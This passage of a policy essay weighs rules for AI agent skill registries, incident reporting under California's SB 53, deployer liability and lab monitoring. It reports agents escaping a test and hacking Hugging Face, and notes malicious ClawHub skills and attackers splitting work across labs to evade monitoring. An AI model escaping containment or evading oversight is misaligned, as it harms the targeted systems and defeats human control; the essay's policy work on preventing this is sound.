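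SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet it. Officials would want to study this kind of break-in before anyone dies. The law should require a report of any serious unauthorised access, and the report should list the scaffold, tools and permissions as well as the model. Without those details, nobody could tell whether the model or the software around it had changed. A lower threshold would produce more reports, and Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident reports.

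**Registry duties.** A law that only required registries to scan their skills would achieve little, because a scanner that misses three-quarters of the problems would satisfy it. Automatically blocking every flagged skill would remove many acceptable ones. The language-model scanner flagged about 19% of the skills that the human reviewers considered acceptable. At that rate, a registry with 50,000 acceptable skills would wrongly remove more than 9,000.

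Reviewing every listing by hand would be expensive. ClawHub added about 350 listings a day in the spring, so at 15 minutes each it would have needed about 11 people reviewing eight hours a day, every day. Reviewing only the most-downloaded tenth would take about 1,600 hours and cover 47% of downloads. New malicious skills could still hurt people before they became popular, so a registry would also need a fast way to take skills down and warn everyone who had installed them.

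It should also keep records. ClawHub's public archive of skill files and the text of its comments became unavailable while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, which would hamper anyone investigating an attack. Recording versions would also help with accidents. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a rewrite of OpenClaw that broke many skills at once because the project had not promised to keep its interfaces stable between versions. These duties should apply only above a certain number of downloads, so that a volunteer who lists twenty plugins on a web page doesn't need legal staff to comply.

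A deployer, the person or business that puts an agent to work, chooses which files the agent can open and which commands need approval. Making deployers liable for careless choices therefore puts the cost on someone who can prevent the harm. If a hospital gives an unreviewed plugin access to patient records, it should not be able to blame the plugin's author for everything. Liability is a weak deterrent against criminals and against individuals who couldn't pay for the damage. Automatic liability would also be unfair to a small clinic that had followed a registry's advice, so deployers should be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care.

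**Monitoring of hosted use.** A lab that hosts a model can see the instructions in any skill an agent opens. It could notice the same malicious skill in thousands of accounts, which no single user could do, and alert the registry. It could also keep the records that prosecutors would need in the hospital case. But it would have to read a lot of private work, and an attacker could split a job between several labs so that none saw all of it. Monitoring would also have partly missed the fake prerequisites on ClawHub, because victims could install the program themselves, outside any conversation with the model. If a model with open weights runs on a private computer, the lab receives no text at all.
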